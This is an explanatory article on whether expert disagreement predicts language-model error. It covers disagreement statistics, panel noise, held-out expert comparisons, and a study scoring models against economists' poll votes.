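# Does disagreement among experts show where language models are likely to be wrong?

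## What expert disagreement and model error mean, and why the two are linked

Experts who answer the same question independently often disagree, and they disagree much more on some questions than on others. Inter-expert disagreement is the spread of their answers on a single item, which can be a question, a text, an image or a quantity to estimate. Researchers who test language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text) sometimes collect several expert answers per item, usually to build an answer key. The spread of those answers may also be useful if it helps predict which items a model will get wrong or explain why.

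Suppose five wildlife biologists estimate how many wolves live in two places. They answer 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 for a fenced reserve where most of the wolves wear radio collars, and 20, 40, 80, 160 and 200 for a mountain range that nobody has surveyed. A language model answers 108 for the reserve and 150 for the mountains. The biologists' closer agreement about the reserve is a reason to trust the model's first answer more than its second only under certain assumptions about why the biologists differ and what counts as a mistake by the model.

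### Measuring the spread

The usual measure of disagreement between numerical estimates is the standard deviation. It is the square root of the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of experts before the root is taken. Both sets of wolf estimates average 100. The squared distances for the reserve add up to 250, so the standard deviation is √(250/4), or 7.9 wolves. For the mountains it is √(24,000/4), or 77.5. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which is 0.08 for the reserve and 0.77 for the mountains. The coefficient has no units, so it can be used to compare items measured in different units, but it is unreliable when the mean is close to zero.

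For categories, the simplest measure is the majority share. If three of five doctors see a fracture on an X-ray, the share is 3/5 = 0.6. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this share to measure how certain an answer is. Gini impurity carries much the same information. For a yes/no item it equals 2p(1−p), where p is the share of experts who say yes, so the fracture scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. This is the chance that two answers picked at random from the panel (putting the first back before picking the second) will differ, and it runs from 0 for a unanimous panel to 0.5 for an even split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses the same formula for cross-model disagreement, the spread of answers that different language models give to one item. Others prefer the variance, p(1−p), which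 is half the Gini impurity and ranks items in the same order.

All of these need several answers per item. As Elangovan and colleagues point out, an item's certainty is unknown when it has only one answer. Small panels are not much better, since five experts on a yes/no item can produce only three majority shares (0.6, 0.8 and 1). When Aroyo and Welty had paid crowd workers label medical sentences in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), the distribution of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence. Few expert panels are that large, so the measured spread on any one item is a rough estimate.

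Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement across a whole set of items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, or 40%. Because 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, pairing the marks at random would produce disagreement only about 44% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095, barely above chance.

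The same correction can make a careful panel look unreliable when one category is rare. In one of the sets of texts that Nakamura and colleagues coded, pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37. A low alpha therefore doesn't show that experts disagree on most items, and it can't show which items they disagree on. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend two related measures, Cohen's kappa for two raters and Fleiss' kappa when all raters see all items, and recommend alpha when some ratings are missing.

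### What the model is scored against

A model's raw error is the distance between its answer and a reference answer. The reference may be a panel's consensus (its mean, majority, or most common answer), one expert's answer, or a known outcome such as a later count.

Suppose a genetic census eventually finds 130 wolves in the reserve, where all five biologists had relied on the same out-of-date list of collars, and 150 in the mountains. To judge the biologists on the same terms as the model, we can score each one against the mean of the other four. The model's average errors against those same means are 8 in the reserve and 50 in the mountains, the same as against the full panel.

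| | Reserve | Mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Model's raw error against the panel | 8 | 50 |
| Average error of a held-out biologist | 7.5 | 80 |
| Model's excess error (first row minus second) | 0.5 | −30 |
| Model's raw error against the census | 22 | 0 |
| Average biologist's error against the census | 30 | 74 |

Measured against the panel's consensus, the model's error was six times larger in the mountains. Its excess error there is negative because it was still closer to the consensus than a typical biologist was. Measured against the census, the model was wrong only on the item where the experts agreed. These numbers are invented, but every study of this kind has to choose between measuring error against a panel and measuring it against something independent, such as a census. The choice matters all the more because error measured against a panel tends to rise with disagreement even for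 a perfect model.

Using a single expert as the reference can keep the answer key separate from the measure of disagreement. If the same answers supply both, the two are not independent. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this by using two coders to determine whether a text is disputed and scoring the models against a third. Elangovan and colleagues instead use the majority answer of five radiologists as the reference and test three other radiologists alongside the models. They also reject the common shortcut of having a senior adjudicator break ties and treating the result as settled. The ruling is one more expert's opinion, and a different adjudicator might have ruled differently.

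*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the link between ambiguity and error depends on the definition of error. It analyses 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators (people who attach labels to data) had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the annotators judged all the labels and reasons without knowing who had given them. When "error" meant departing from the consensus, the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous pairs. When it meant giving a label that the same annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs. Part of the ninefold figure results from the method, because Chew and colleagues used the pattern of labels to identify the ambiguous pairs. Still, when the annotators reviewed their own labels that departed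 from the consensus, they mostly accepted them.

### From noise to information

For decades researchers paid little attention to such distinctions. A typical project collected two or three expert labels per item and had someone reduce them to one "gold" label, according to *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021). Larger projects used votes or statistics. The classic statistical method, which *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces to Dawid and Skene in 1979, alternates between guessing each item's true label and estimating how often each annotator errs, until both stop changing. It assumes that every item has one true label and that disagreement comes from unreliable annotators. Other researchers threw out the disputed items.

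Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption directly. They asked annotators what relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Annotators disagreed on vague sentences and agreed on clear ones, so their disagreement carried information about the sentence. Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of sentences. They were more likely than lay workers to mark a relation that the sentence did not state, because they knew it to be true, so expertise can itself add to disagreement. Aroyo and Welty also claimed that outside mathematics, truth is relative and closely tied to consensus. Their evidence does not require this claim, which is hard to reconcile with cases like the reserve, where a panel agrees and is wrong.

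The milder claim gained support, but practice has been slow to change. Uma and colleagues compared ways of training models and found that, where each item had many good labels, models did better when trained on all the labels than on a single one. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences in which each answer is plausible, because "disagreement" suggests that the answers cannot all be right, and reserved "error" for things like lapses of attention. Plank also noted that most papers proposing new methods for learning from variation still evaluated them against single labels. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, describe a "consensus trap" in which annotation practice still treats disagreement as technical noise.

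Kraus and Kroll more usefully argue that the answer depends on the task. If two people get different counts of a name in a document, at least one has miscounted. But if they disagree over whether a remark is sexist, the disagreement may itself be a result worth reporting.

### Why experts disagree

A three-to-two split looks the same whatever produced it, but the possible causes lead to different expectations about a model.

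The mountain wolves are an example of a knowledge gap, where the question has a definite answer but the experts lack the facts to settle it. A model with no better facts should also turn out to be far from the census count, but no further than the experts are, so its raw error would be large and its excess error near zero. New evidence should reduce both the spread of the experts' estimates and the model's error.

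Task ambiguity means that the item or its instructions allow more than one defensible reading. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences reports that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. A reader who asks why the shortage mattered will take this to mean that antibiotics treat typhus, while a literal reader will not. A model also has to pick a reading, and it will often miss the majority's even if it has the medical knowledge. Clearer instructions should help in such cases. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of coding rules, alpha among their three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also moved closer to the coders. The coders had already judged the same texts once and had helped write the new rules, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

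People can also agree on how to classify something while missing important differences. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose rules for classifying violence on television produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Experts with differing standards interpret an item the same way but judge it by different criteria. Chew and colleagues give the example of the remark "You're being ridiculous", which one annotator calls offensive on two occasions and another calls inoffensive on both. A model that applies one consistent standard will match either the strict judges or the lenient ones, so its score will depend on which group is in the majority. More facts or a clearer question would not resolve the disagreement, and no later event will show who was right.

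Finally, people sometimes disagree because one of them has made a careless mistake. In another of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, an annotator correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, then rejects the same claim on a second pass. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Such mistakes give no reason to expect a model to fail on the same items, and in a large panel the other annotators outvote them. But when the reference answer comes from one person, a mistake in it makes a model's correct answer count as an error. An answer key can also contradict a unanimous panel. Uma and colleagues show a photograph officially labelled "street" that every annotator had labelled "inside city".

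Researchers have not settled how common each cause is. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, interpret earlier studies as showing that most disagreement comes from systematic causes, not carelessness. But Uma and colleagues report some disagreement on 64% of items in one large collection of judgments about what pronouns and similar phrases refer to, and they attribute only about an eighth of those cases to ambiguity. The mix of causes evidently varies with the task and the labellers.

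### Whether a model shares the experts' gaps

We should expect models to share experts' gaps in knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. If nobody has counted the wolves, no text contains the count. But a model can share a gap without detecting it. Ni and colleagues asked models to predict how human annotators would divide over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On the items that divided annotators most, models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer predicted the split better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. A confident answer from such a model is weak evidence that experts would agree.

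A model may also lack the gap in knowledge that makes a question hard for people. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave people and models 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word, and collected three human answers to each. For 43 puzzles, all three answers were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% of the whole set and 72.5% of those 43, so the puzzles that were hardest for people were also harder for the model, but it still solved most of them. The clues come from Dutch Wikipedia, and a simple keyword search of the source descriptions found the answer 69% of the time, so the breadth of the model's training data probably explains much of its advantage. A model might have the same advantage over experts who disagree because the relevant facts are scattered across a literature too large for any of them to read.

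Models also have weaknesses of their own, on items that people find fairly easy. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) includes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern", while the model answered "torch". Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies in which models graded schoolchildren's short written answers. How closely human graders agreed on a question had no detectable effect on how well the models did, and some of the questions that were easiest for the human graders were the hardest for the models. One possible cause is children's spelling, which a teacher can usually decipher but which breaks up into fragments that are rare in a model's training data. The pool covers only ten questions, too few to rule out a modest link, and newer models have long since overtaken the GPT models that Hardy discusses,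 GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. But experts' answers don't reveal weaknesses of this kind, so a model can be wrong even where the experts all agree.

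## Why measured error rises with disagreement even for a perfect model

A panel's consensus is an estimate of what experts in general think. A different panel would produce a slightly different average or, on a close question, perhaps a different majority. The more experts differ, the more the result depends on who is on the panel. Even a model that always gave the ideal answer would therefore sometimes miss the panel's answer, and its measured error would be highest where the experts disagree most.

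### When the answers are numbers

Suppose experts' estimates scatter independently around a true mean, the average that an unlimited supply of such experts would give, with standard deviation s. The average of n estimates will miss the true mean by some amount e, and over many panels e² averages s²/n. A model that misses the true mean by d is then d − e away from the panel, and the square of that distance is d² − 2de + e². The middle term averages zero, because panels err upwards as much as downwards and the model hasn't seen their answers. That leaves:

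expected squared error against the panel = d² + s²/n

For a perfect model, d is zero, so all of its measured error comes from the panel. With five experts, its typical (root-mean-square) error is √(20²/5) = 8.9 on an item where s is 20, and √(5²/5) = 2.2 where s is 5. The biologists' estimates of wolf numbers had spreads of 77.5 for the mountains and 7.9 for the reserve, so a perfect model would typically miss their average by about 35 wolves for the mountains and 3.5 for the reserve. This tenfold difference is larger than the imaginary model's sixfold difference.

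The effect is weaker for bad models. If a model is always 10 away from the true mean, its measured error rises only from 10.2 to 13.4 as s goes from 5 to 20. As models improve, d shrinks and the panel's noise makes up more of the measured error. If a study finds a closer link between disagreement and error in newer models, the reason might be only that those models are more accurate.

Noisy ratings also limit correlations. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a classifier that predicts how safe a place in an image looks to people. The highest expected correlation between any model's predictions and the average ratings is the square root of the averages' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between images. That limit was about 0.74 in this study. The classifier's correlation was 0.26, so noisy ratings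 explain only part of its poor performance. Its correlation with individual ratings, which are noisier than the averages, was 0.125.

### When the answers are categories

In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat an expert's answer to a yes/no question as the toss of a biased coin. They assume that the reference is the panel's majority answer, that each expert gives this answer with the same probability p, and that experts answer independently. The number of matches on N items then follows the binomial distribution, and an expert's expected accuracy is p. If p is 0.6, the chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 items is about 1.6 in 100,000. If p is 0.9, it is over 99%. Elangovan and colleagues tried the coin-toss model on chest X-rays, and radiologists from outside the panel came close to the predicted accuracy.

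Flipping a coin scores 50% on average, whatever the experts think. An expert beats that by 40 percentage points when p is 0.9 but by only 10 when p is 0.6. By the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level), it takes about 20 items to tell the expert from the coin flipper when p is 0.9 and about 400 when p is 0.6. A test made up of disputed items is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model is good.

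Many studies report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of positive items found. It also depends on how rare the positives are. If experts depart from the majority equally often on positive and negative items, Elangovan and colleagues calculate an expected F1 of 2mp/(2mp + 1 − p), where m is the share of positive items and p is the chance that an expert matches the majority. When p is 0.9, the expected F1 is 0.90 if half the items are positive, 0.64 if a tenth are, and 0.15 if one in a hundred is. So an expert can get a very low F1 on a rare disease even though the experts seldom disagree.

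The binomial model treats the majority's share of the votes as a good estimate of p. But some answer has to win in a panel of five, so the winning answer gets 69% of the votes on average even if the profession is evenly divided. The binomial model also describes only a test-taker who behaves like one more expert, whereas a language model can give the more popular answer every time.

Suppose 60% of all experts favour one of two answers. Most members of a five-person panel will choose that answer 68% of the time (0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 for exactly three, four and five members), so a predictor that always gives it will match the panel's majority 68% of the time. A single expert from outside the panel matches the majority if both favour the popular answer (0.6 × 0.68) or both favour the other one (0.4 × 0.32), which adds up to about 54%. If 90% of experts favour the answer, the predictor matches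 99% of the time and the outside expert 89%.

| Share of all experts favouring the answer | Perfect predictor matches the panel's majority | Another expert matches it | Predictor's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 68.3% | 53.7% | 14.6 |
| 70% | 83.7% | 63.5% | 20.2 |
| 80% | 94.2% | 76.5% | 17.7 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 89.3% | 9.8 |

The perfect predictor's raw error falls from 32% to 1% between the second row and the last. Its advantage over another expert is largest when experts are moderately divided, and disappears when they are evenly split or unanimous. So even for a perfect predictor, excess error doesn't consistently rise or fall with disagreement.

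Larger panels reduce the problem. With 60% support, the perfect predictor matches the majority of 15 experts 79% of the time and the majority of 101 experts 98% of the time. But Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue that a score near 100% is misleading when the question has no single right answer. If 40% of people reasonably disagree with the majority, the predictor satisfies only the other 60%. Their paper, *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommends scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. Error still rises with disagreement under this method, because the lowest possible error against a randomly chosen rater is 1 minus the share of the most popular answer (Inoshita, 2026, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*). That is 40% when 60% agree and 10% when 90% agree.

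When labels come from the votes of a few raters, as is common, better models concentrate their errors on disputed items even more. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studied videos of gallbladder removals, in which surgeons should expose certain structures before they clip anything. Three raters from a pool of 20 judged whether each surgeon had done so. If 12 of the 20 would pass a video, three raters picked at random will still fail it by majority vote 34% of the time, and six out of seven of those votes will be two to one. A program that knew the whole pool's opinion would pass the video, and would be marked wrong whenever the three raters failed it.

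Xiang and colleagues prove that, among programs that wrongly pass the same overall share of failed videos, the one with perfect knowledge of the pool wrongly passes the largest number of disputed ones. They tuned a real program to wrongly pass about 10% of failed videos, and in the final test it wrongly passed 8 of the 39 disputed ones, or 21%. During development, more accurate programs also tended to do worse on disputed videos, although the evidence for that trend was weak.

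### Whether agreement sets a ceiling

A model can agree with experts more than the experts agree with one another, although researchers have often claimed otherwise. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They simulated pairs of annotators whose chance of saying yes depended on a single number, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. The model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The annotators' answers varied by chance, but the model learned their general tendency and always gave the more likely answer. Its lead grew when one annotator was more inclined than the other to say yes, because it learned a compromise between them. The lead shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the annotators used information that the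 model lacked.

Simple arithmetic gives the same result. If 60% of experts favour one of two answers, two experts picked at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but a model that always gives the popular answer will agree with a random expert 60% of the time. Both figures fall as experts become more evenly divided, so agreement among experts helps predict a model's score but does not limit it. Richie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the two in their simulations, and suspect this is one reason people still believe that agreement sets a ceiling on the score.

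Elangovan and colleagues reply that models may outscore people by luck when scores are low. They also say that when support is 60% (p = 0.6), expected accuracy is about 60% for people and machines alike, and scores above 80% are almost impossible. They are right about the very high scores, since even the perfect predictor has less than a 1% chance of matching at least 80 out of 100 five-person majorities at that level of support. But it matches 68% on average, so a machine's expected accuracy can exceed 60%.

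Any given reference limits how low a model's measured error can go, but the limit depends on how opinion divides among all experts, and a few labels per item aren't enough to determine that. Inoshita tried to estimate the limit for a collection of texts labelled with emotions by an average of 3.4 people each. Estimates of the share of one classifier's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. (A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had done better than possible.) The only claim that passed every check was that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

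Low agreement among experts limits their own accuracy. If a question has one right answer, two experts who disagree can't both be right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that the experts' average accuracy can be no higher than the square root of their average agreement, where that average includes each expert's 100% agreement with themselves. The proof assumes that one expert being right never makes another less likely to be right. If five experts agree with one another 52% of the time, their average accuracy is at most 78%. The result does not limit a model's accuracy, which could be higher.

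### Noise from small panels

If three coders each give the same label with probability 0.8 on every item, they will be unanimous on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the items and split on the other 48%, although every item is equally ambiguous. Sorting these items into "agreed" and "disputed" therefore separates them only by chance. Panels can also agree by chance when opinion is evenly divided, as a quarter of three-person panels and about 6% of five-person panels will. Numerical estimates have the same problem. If the true standard deviation is 20 and the estimates follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among five experts can be as low as 7 or as high as 33.

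If the reference answer comes from a source other than the coders' votes, this noise hides part of any real link between disagreement and error, because each group contains many items that belong in the other. If the reference comes from the same votes, the noise can create a link where none exists. Suppose each coder picks one label 80% of the time, and a perfect predictor always gives that label. On split items, two of the three coders chose the other label 20% of the time, so the predictor's measured error rate is 20%, compared with 1.5% on unanimous items. The rate is 13 times higher on the split items, even though they are no harder than the rest.

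This makes a common kind of result hard to interpret. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects judged whether YouTube comments were sexist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on such comments were wrong on 30–45% of the comments the speakers disagreed on, and on 9–23% of those they agreed on. But the same three votes determined both which comments were disputed and which answers were correct. About 31% of comments in the combined test were disputed. At that rate, if the three votes on each comment were an independent sample of speakers' opinions, a perfect model could have been wrong on anywhere from 12% to 50% of the disputed comments, depending on how opinion varied between comments.

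The direction of the errors is more informative. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly called comments sexist when the majority had not, often because the comments contained religious advice about modesty. All three speakers had judged many of those comments not sexist. The smaller models more often missed sexism that was only implied. If the majority of the three speakers happened to differ from the more widely held answer, any model that gave that answer would be marked wrong, so this can't explain why the two kinds of model made opposite mistakes.

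### Experts who are wrong together

So far the experts' errors have been independent and tended to cancel out. Now suppose that every expert's estimate is also too high by the same amount b. A model that gives the true value will then have an expected squared error of b² + s²/n against the panel. With b at 20, s at 5 and five experts, its typical measured error is 20.1, compared with 2.2 for a model that shares the experts' bias. Adding experts would reduce s²/n but not b², and b can't be detected from the spread of their answers because it shifts them all equally. The biologists who all trusted an out-of-date list of collars shared an error of this kind.

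Experts' mistakes can distort the score just as much when the labels are categories. Resnick and colleagues imagine a set of yes/no labels of which 90% are correct. A perfect classifier would score 90% against them, but a classifier that is right only 80% of the time would get the same score if it repeated all of the experts' mistakes and added as many of its own. Without knowing how the model's errors relate to the experts', nobody can tell from the score whether its true accuracy is 80%, 100% or something in between. Language models learn from what experts write, so it would be unwise to assume that their errors are unrelated to the experts'.

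Comparing experts with an outside standard can show that they tend to depart from it on the same items. If two experts depart independently at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other at a rate of e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁). For example, two experts who each depart 20% of the time should disagree on 32% of items. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to choose between crystals in 200 pairs, using diagrams of the energies of the crystals' electrons, and compared their choices with those of a numerical score. In 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, the two disagreed less than the formula predicts.

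That count alone doesn't prove that the experts shared a criterion. If some comparisons are hard for everyone, their departures from the standard will cluster on those, which also lowers disagreement. Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts did share a criterion because the gap was too large for difficulty to explain. They also think the experts had noticed something useful, since relying on the score would have excluded known materials with interesting properties. The test shows only that experts depart from the standard together, not whether the experts or the standard is right.

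### Separating the model's error from the panel's

The most direct check is to compare the model with held-out experts, as in the wolf example. Holding experts out matters because including an expert's own estimate in the average makes that expert look more accurate. With five experts and a spread of 20, an expert is typically 17.9 from an average that includes their own estimate, but 22.4 from the average of the other four.

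In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators. They leave out each annotator in turn and count how often the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted annotator does. Because a model is cheaper, they allow it to do slightly worse, and they accept it as a substitute if it passes against at least half of the annotators. They also prove that the ideal model under this test gives the majority answer or the mean. A model that shares a panel's bias will therefore pass easily. When the annotators disagree a lot, the comparisons become so noisy that even a good model may fail.

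The test needs annotators who have labelled many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by replacing one human label per item with the model's and measuring how much agreement changes. The change is smaller in larger panels because the model's label is in four of the ten pairs of labels in a panel of five, but only nine of the 45 in a panel of ten. Results from panels of different sizes therefore need adjusting before they are compared.

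Excess error, the model's error minus a held-out expert's, removes the effect of noise in the reference. Suppose the model is a distance d from the true mean and the experts' answers have standard deviation s. Against the average of four other experts, the model's expected squared error is d² + s²/4 and the held-out expert's is s² + s²/4, so the excess is d² − s². This still changes with disagreement. If a model is always 10 away from the true mean, its excess squared error is 75 where s is 5 and −300 where s is 20, because the experts are less accurate on the second item. For a model whose accuracy never changes, raw error rises with disagreement and excess error falls, so studies should report both.

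Researchers can check whether the model itself is further off on disputed items by subtracting an estimate of s²/n from its squared error. The result means little for a single item, because it depends on how far that panel's mean happened to fall from the true mean of expert opinion. Averaged over many items, it estimates d², the model's squared distance from that true mean.

Splitting the panel avoids using the same votes both to sort the items and to score the model. Inoshita randomly divides the annotators of each text into two groups, uses one to estimate how ambiguous the text is, and scores the classifier against the other. In the example of the three coders, labels from a second group would give the perfect predictor the same error rate on "agreed" and "disputed" items, as they should. But a smaller group gives a noisier reference. If ten experts have a spread of 20, a perfect model's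 typical error is 6.3 against the average of all ten and 8.9 against the average of five. Splitting stops luck in the sorting from creating a link between disagreement and error, but measured error will still rise on items where experts really do differ more.

Using known outcomes as the reference, instead of the panel's consensus, removes the panel's noise and bias. Resnick and colleagues recommend using outcomes whenever they exist, even for only some of the items. For example, a biopsy can settle what a scan showed, and a forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. If a model's error against outcomes is still larger where experts disagree, noise in the panel's consensus can't be the reason. Outcomes can also expose a mistake that the model and all of the experts share, which no reanalysis of the experts' answers can do.

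## Economists voting on policy statements

Economists can rarely settle policy disputes by looking at outcomes. If a government raises the minimum wage, nobody can observe the same country in the same year without the rise. Researchers who want to score a language model on such questions therefore tend to use economists' opinions. The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school has one long public record of these opinions. It regularly polls three panels of senior professors at leading American and European universities, according to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*.

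Each panellist responds to a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. One statement was that cancelling most of the US government's foreign aid programmes would have no measurable effect on growth in the recipient countries over five years. The Clark Center's *Markus Brunnermeier* page records that the Princeton economist disagreed, with a confidence of 6, while the median vote was "uncertain". According to Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Ever wish you could commission a quick poll of economic experts*, "uncertain" means that the economist knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous. Panellists who don't feel qualified can choose "no opinion".

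For *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses by 179 economists to 885 propositions from November 2011 to January 2026. On average, about 43 economists gave an opinion on each proposition. Gürdal and Torul then put the propositions to 15 models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They used the same prompt to instruct every model to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of the five answers, justify it briefly and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. They left optional reasoning modes off and did not check whether a different prompt would change the results.

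The reference answer was the modal vote, the most common of the five answers. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash matched it on 64.6% of propositions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 63.6% and xAI's Grok 4.1, the worst, on 45.2%. Most misses were small. GPT-5.2 was within one step of the modal vote on 96.4% of propositions, and Grok 4.1 on 78%.

Some of these misses have more to do with style than with economics. The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of responses and the models in 0.1%, so on a proposition that most economists strongly endorse, nearly every model will be at least one step off. Gürdal and Torul suspect that training teaches models to sound neutral. They inferred an answer from each model's justification by comparing it with sample justifications for the five answers, and concluded that the models' reasons were more emphatic than their votes. But the inferred answers matched the modal vote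 only 28.5% to 38.3% of the time, so the method may be noisy.

### How error rises with disagreement

For their main regression, Gürdal and Torul measured error as the number of steps between a model's answer and the economists' most common vote, averaged over the 15 models. They first regressed this error on the year of the poll alone, then added the standard deviation of the economists' votes and the percentage who voted "uncertain".

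| | Year alone | With the economists' votes added |
|---|---|---|
| Each later year | +0.007 steps | +0.002 steps |
| Each extra step of standard deviation | | +0.431 steps |
| Each extra percentage point voting "uncertain" | | +0.008 steps |
| R² | 0.004 | 0.088 |

A one-step increase in standard deviation is large. A panel split evenly between "agree" and "uncertain" has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and one split evenly between "agree" and "disagree" has a standard deviation of about 1. A half-step increase is associated with 0.22 steps more error, and a 30-percentage-point increase in "uncertain" votes is associated with another 0.24. Together, these increases in error would be equivalent to about seven of the 15 models each moving one step further from the modal vote.

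The regression accounts for 8.8% of the variation in error between propositions (its R²), so it helps very little with a single proposition. Its typical prediction error would be only about 4.5% smaller than if you guessed the average every time. Given two propositions, it would pick the one with the larger error about 60% of the time (assuming bell-shaped distributions), compared with 50% by chance. It would probably do even worse for any one model, because averaging over 15 models smooths out variation specific to each one.

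The models did slightly worse on more recent propositions, but this trend shrinks by about 74% and is no longer statistically significant once the regression controls for the economists' votes. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions, not on recent ones. But the original trend added up to only about 0.1 steps over 14 years and was significant only at the 10% level, so the change is weak evidence for their conclusion.

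### Whether the models are at fault

The coefficients don't fit well with the idea that the models fail on contested questions. The regression predicts about 0.18 steps less error for a panel split between "agree" and "disagree" than for one split between "agree" and "uncertain". The first panel is more sharply divided, but its predicted error is lower because it has no "uncertain" votes. These are extreme cases for a straight-line model, but they show how much the predicted error depends on the "uncertain" share.

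A likely reason is that most models avoid answering "uncertain". Economists who gave an opinion chose it about 26% of the time, against 12.5% for the models and under 1% for Grok 4.1. When "uncertain" is the most common vote, a model that doesn't choose it is always at least one step off. The model has then failed to match the economists, but they may not disagree with each other. If 80% of a panel votes "uncertain", the panel largely agrees that the evidence is ambiguous.

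The panel's most common vote is also less stable when votes split, so even a model that always gives the profession's most common answer will miss the panel's more often. Suppose 45% of all economists would vote "agree", 40% "uncertain" and 15% "disagree". In a random panel of 43, "uncertain" will still come first about 36% of the time, giving this model an average error of 0.36 steps. If the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, it will almost never miss. The regression predicts a difference of only about 0.18 steps between these two propositions, half the difference for this model. Many disputed propositions have a clearer winner than the first one, so panel noise may not account for the whole relationship, but it is large enough to account for much of it.

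Gürdal and Torul acknowledge part of the problem in a footnote, writing that when only 40% of economists choose the leading answer, their measure does not distinguish siding with the dominant view from being right. They repeat the caveat in their conclusion but still say there that the models' apparent expertise depends on how much training data covers a topic.

Individual economists matched the panel's most common vote 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. Gürdal and Torul apparently included each economist's own vote when finding the most common one. If so, 52.4% is the average share of votes that went to the most common answer, and an economist's chance of matching must fall as the panel divides. GPT-5.2's lead of 11 percentage points doesn't prove better judgment, since a predictor that always gives the most common answer should beat individual experts.

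The study comes closest to an expert baseline when it sorts the propositions into thirds by the standard deviation of the economists' answers. Pairs of economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time in the most settled third and 31.2% in the most contested, compared with 79.6% and 61.0% for pairs of models. Gürdal and Torul use these numbers to show that models answer alike, but the economists' figures also show that another economist would match the panel poorly on contested propositions.

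To test whether the models have a weakness of their own, one would compare them with held-out economists in each third, ideally after splitting the panel so that the same votes don't both sort the propositions and set the reference answer. One would also simulate a predictor given the distribution of opinion and measure how much its excess error changes between the thirds. Gürdal and Torul have the individual votes needed for these analyses but report none of them. Their results show that raw error rises somewhat with disagreement, but not whether excess error does.

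### Why these economists disagree

Missing knowledge is one cause of disagreement. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, judged how much academic research existed on each of the panel's first 80 statements. Statements with a large literature had about 25 percentage points fewer "uncertain" votes and 8 points fewer votes against the consensus than statements with no research. The panel divided most over whether fracking for natural gas would significantly increase American exports of goods, a subject with little research at the time and no obvious partisan sides.

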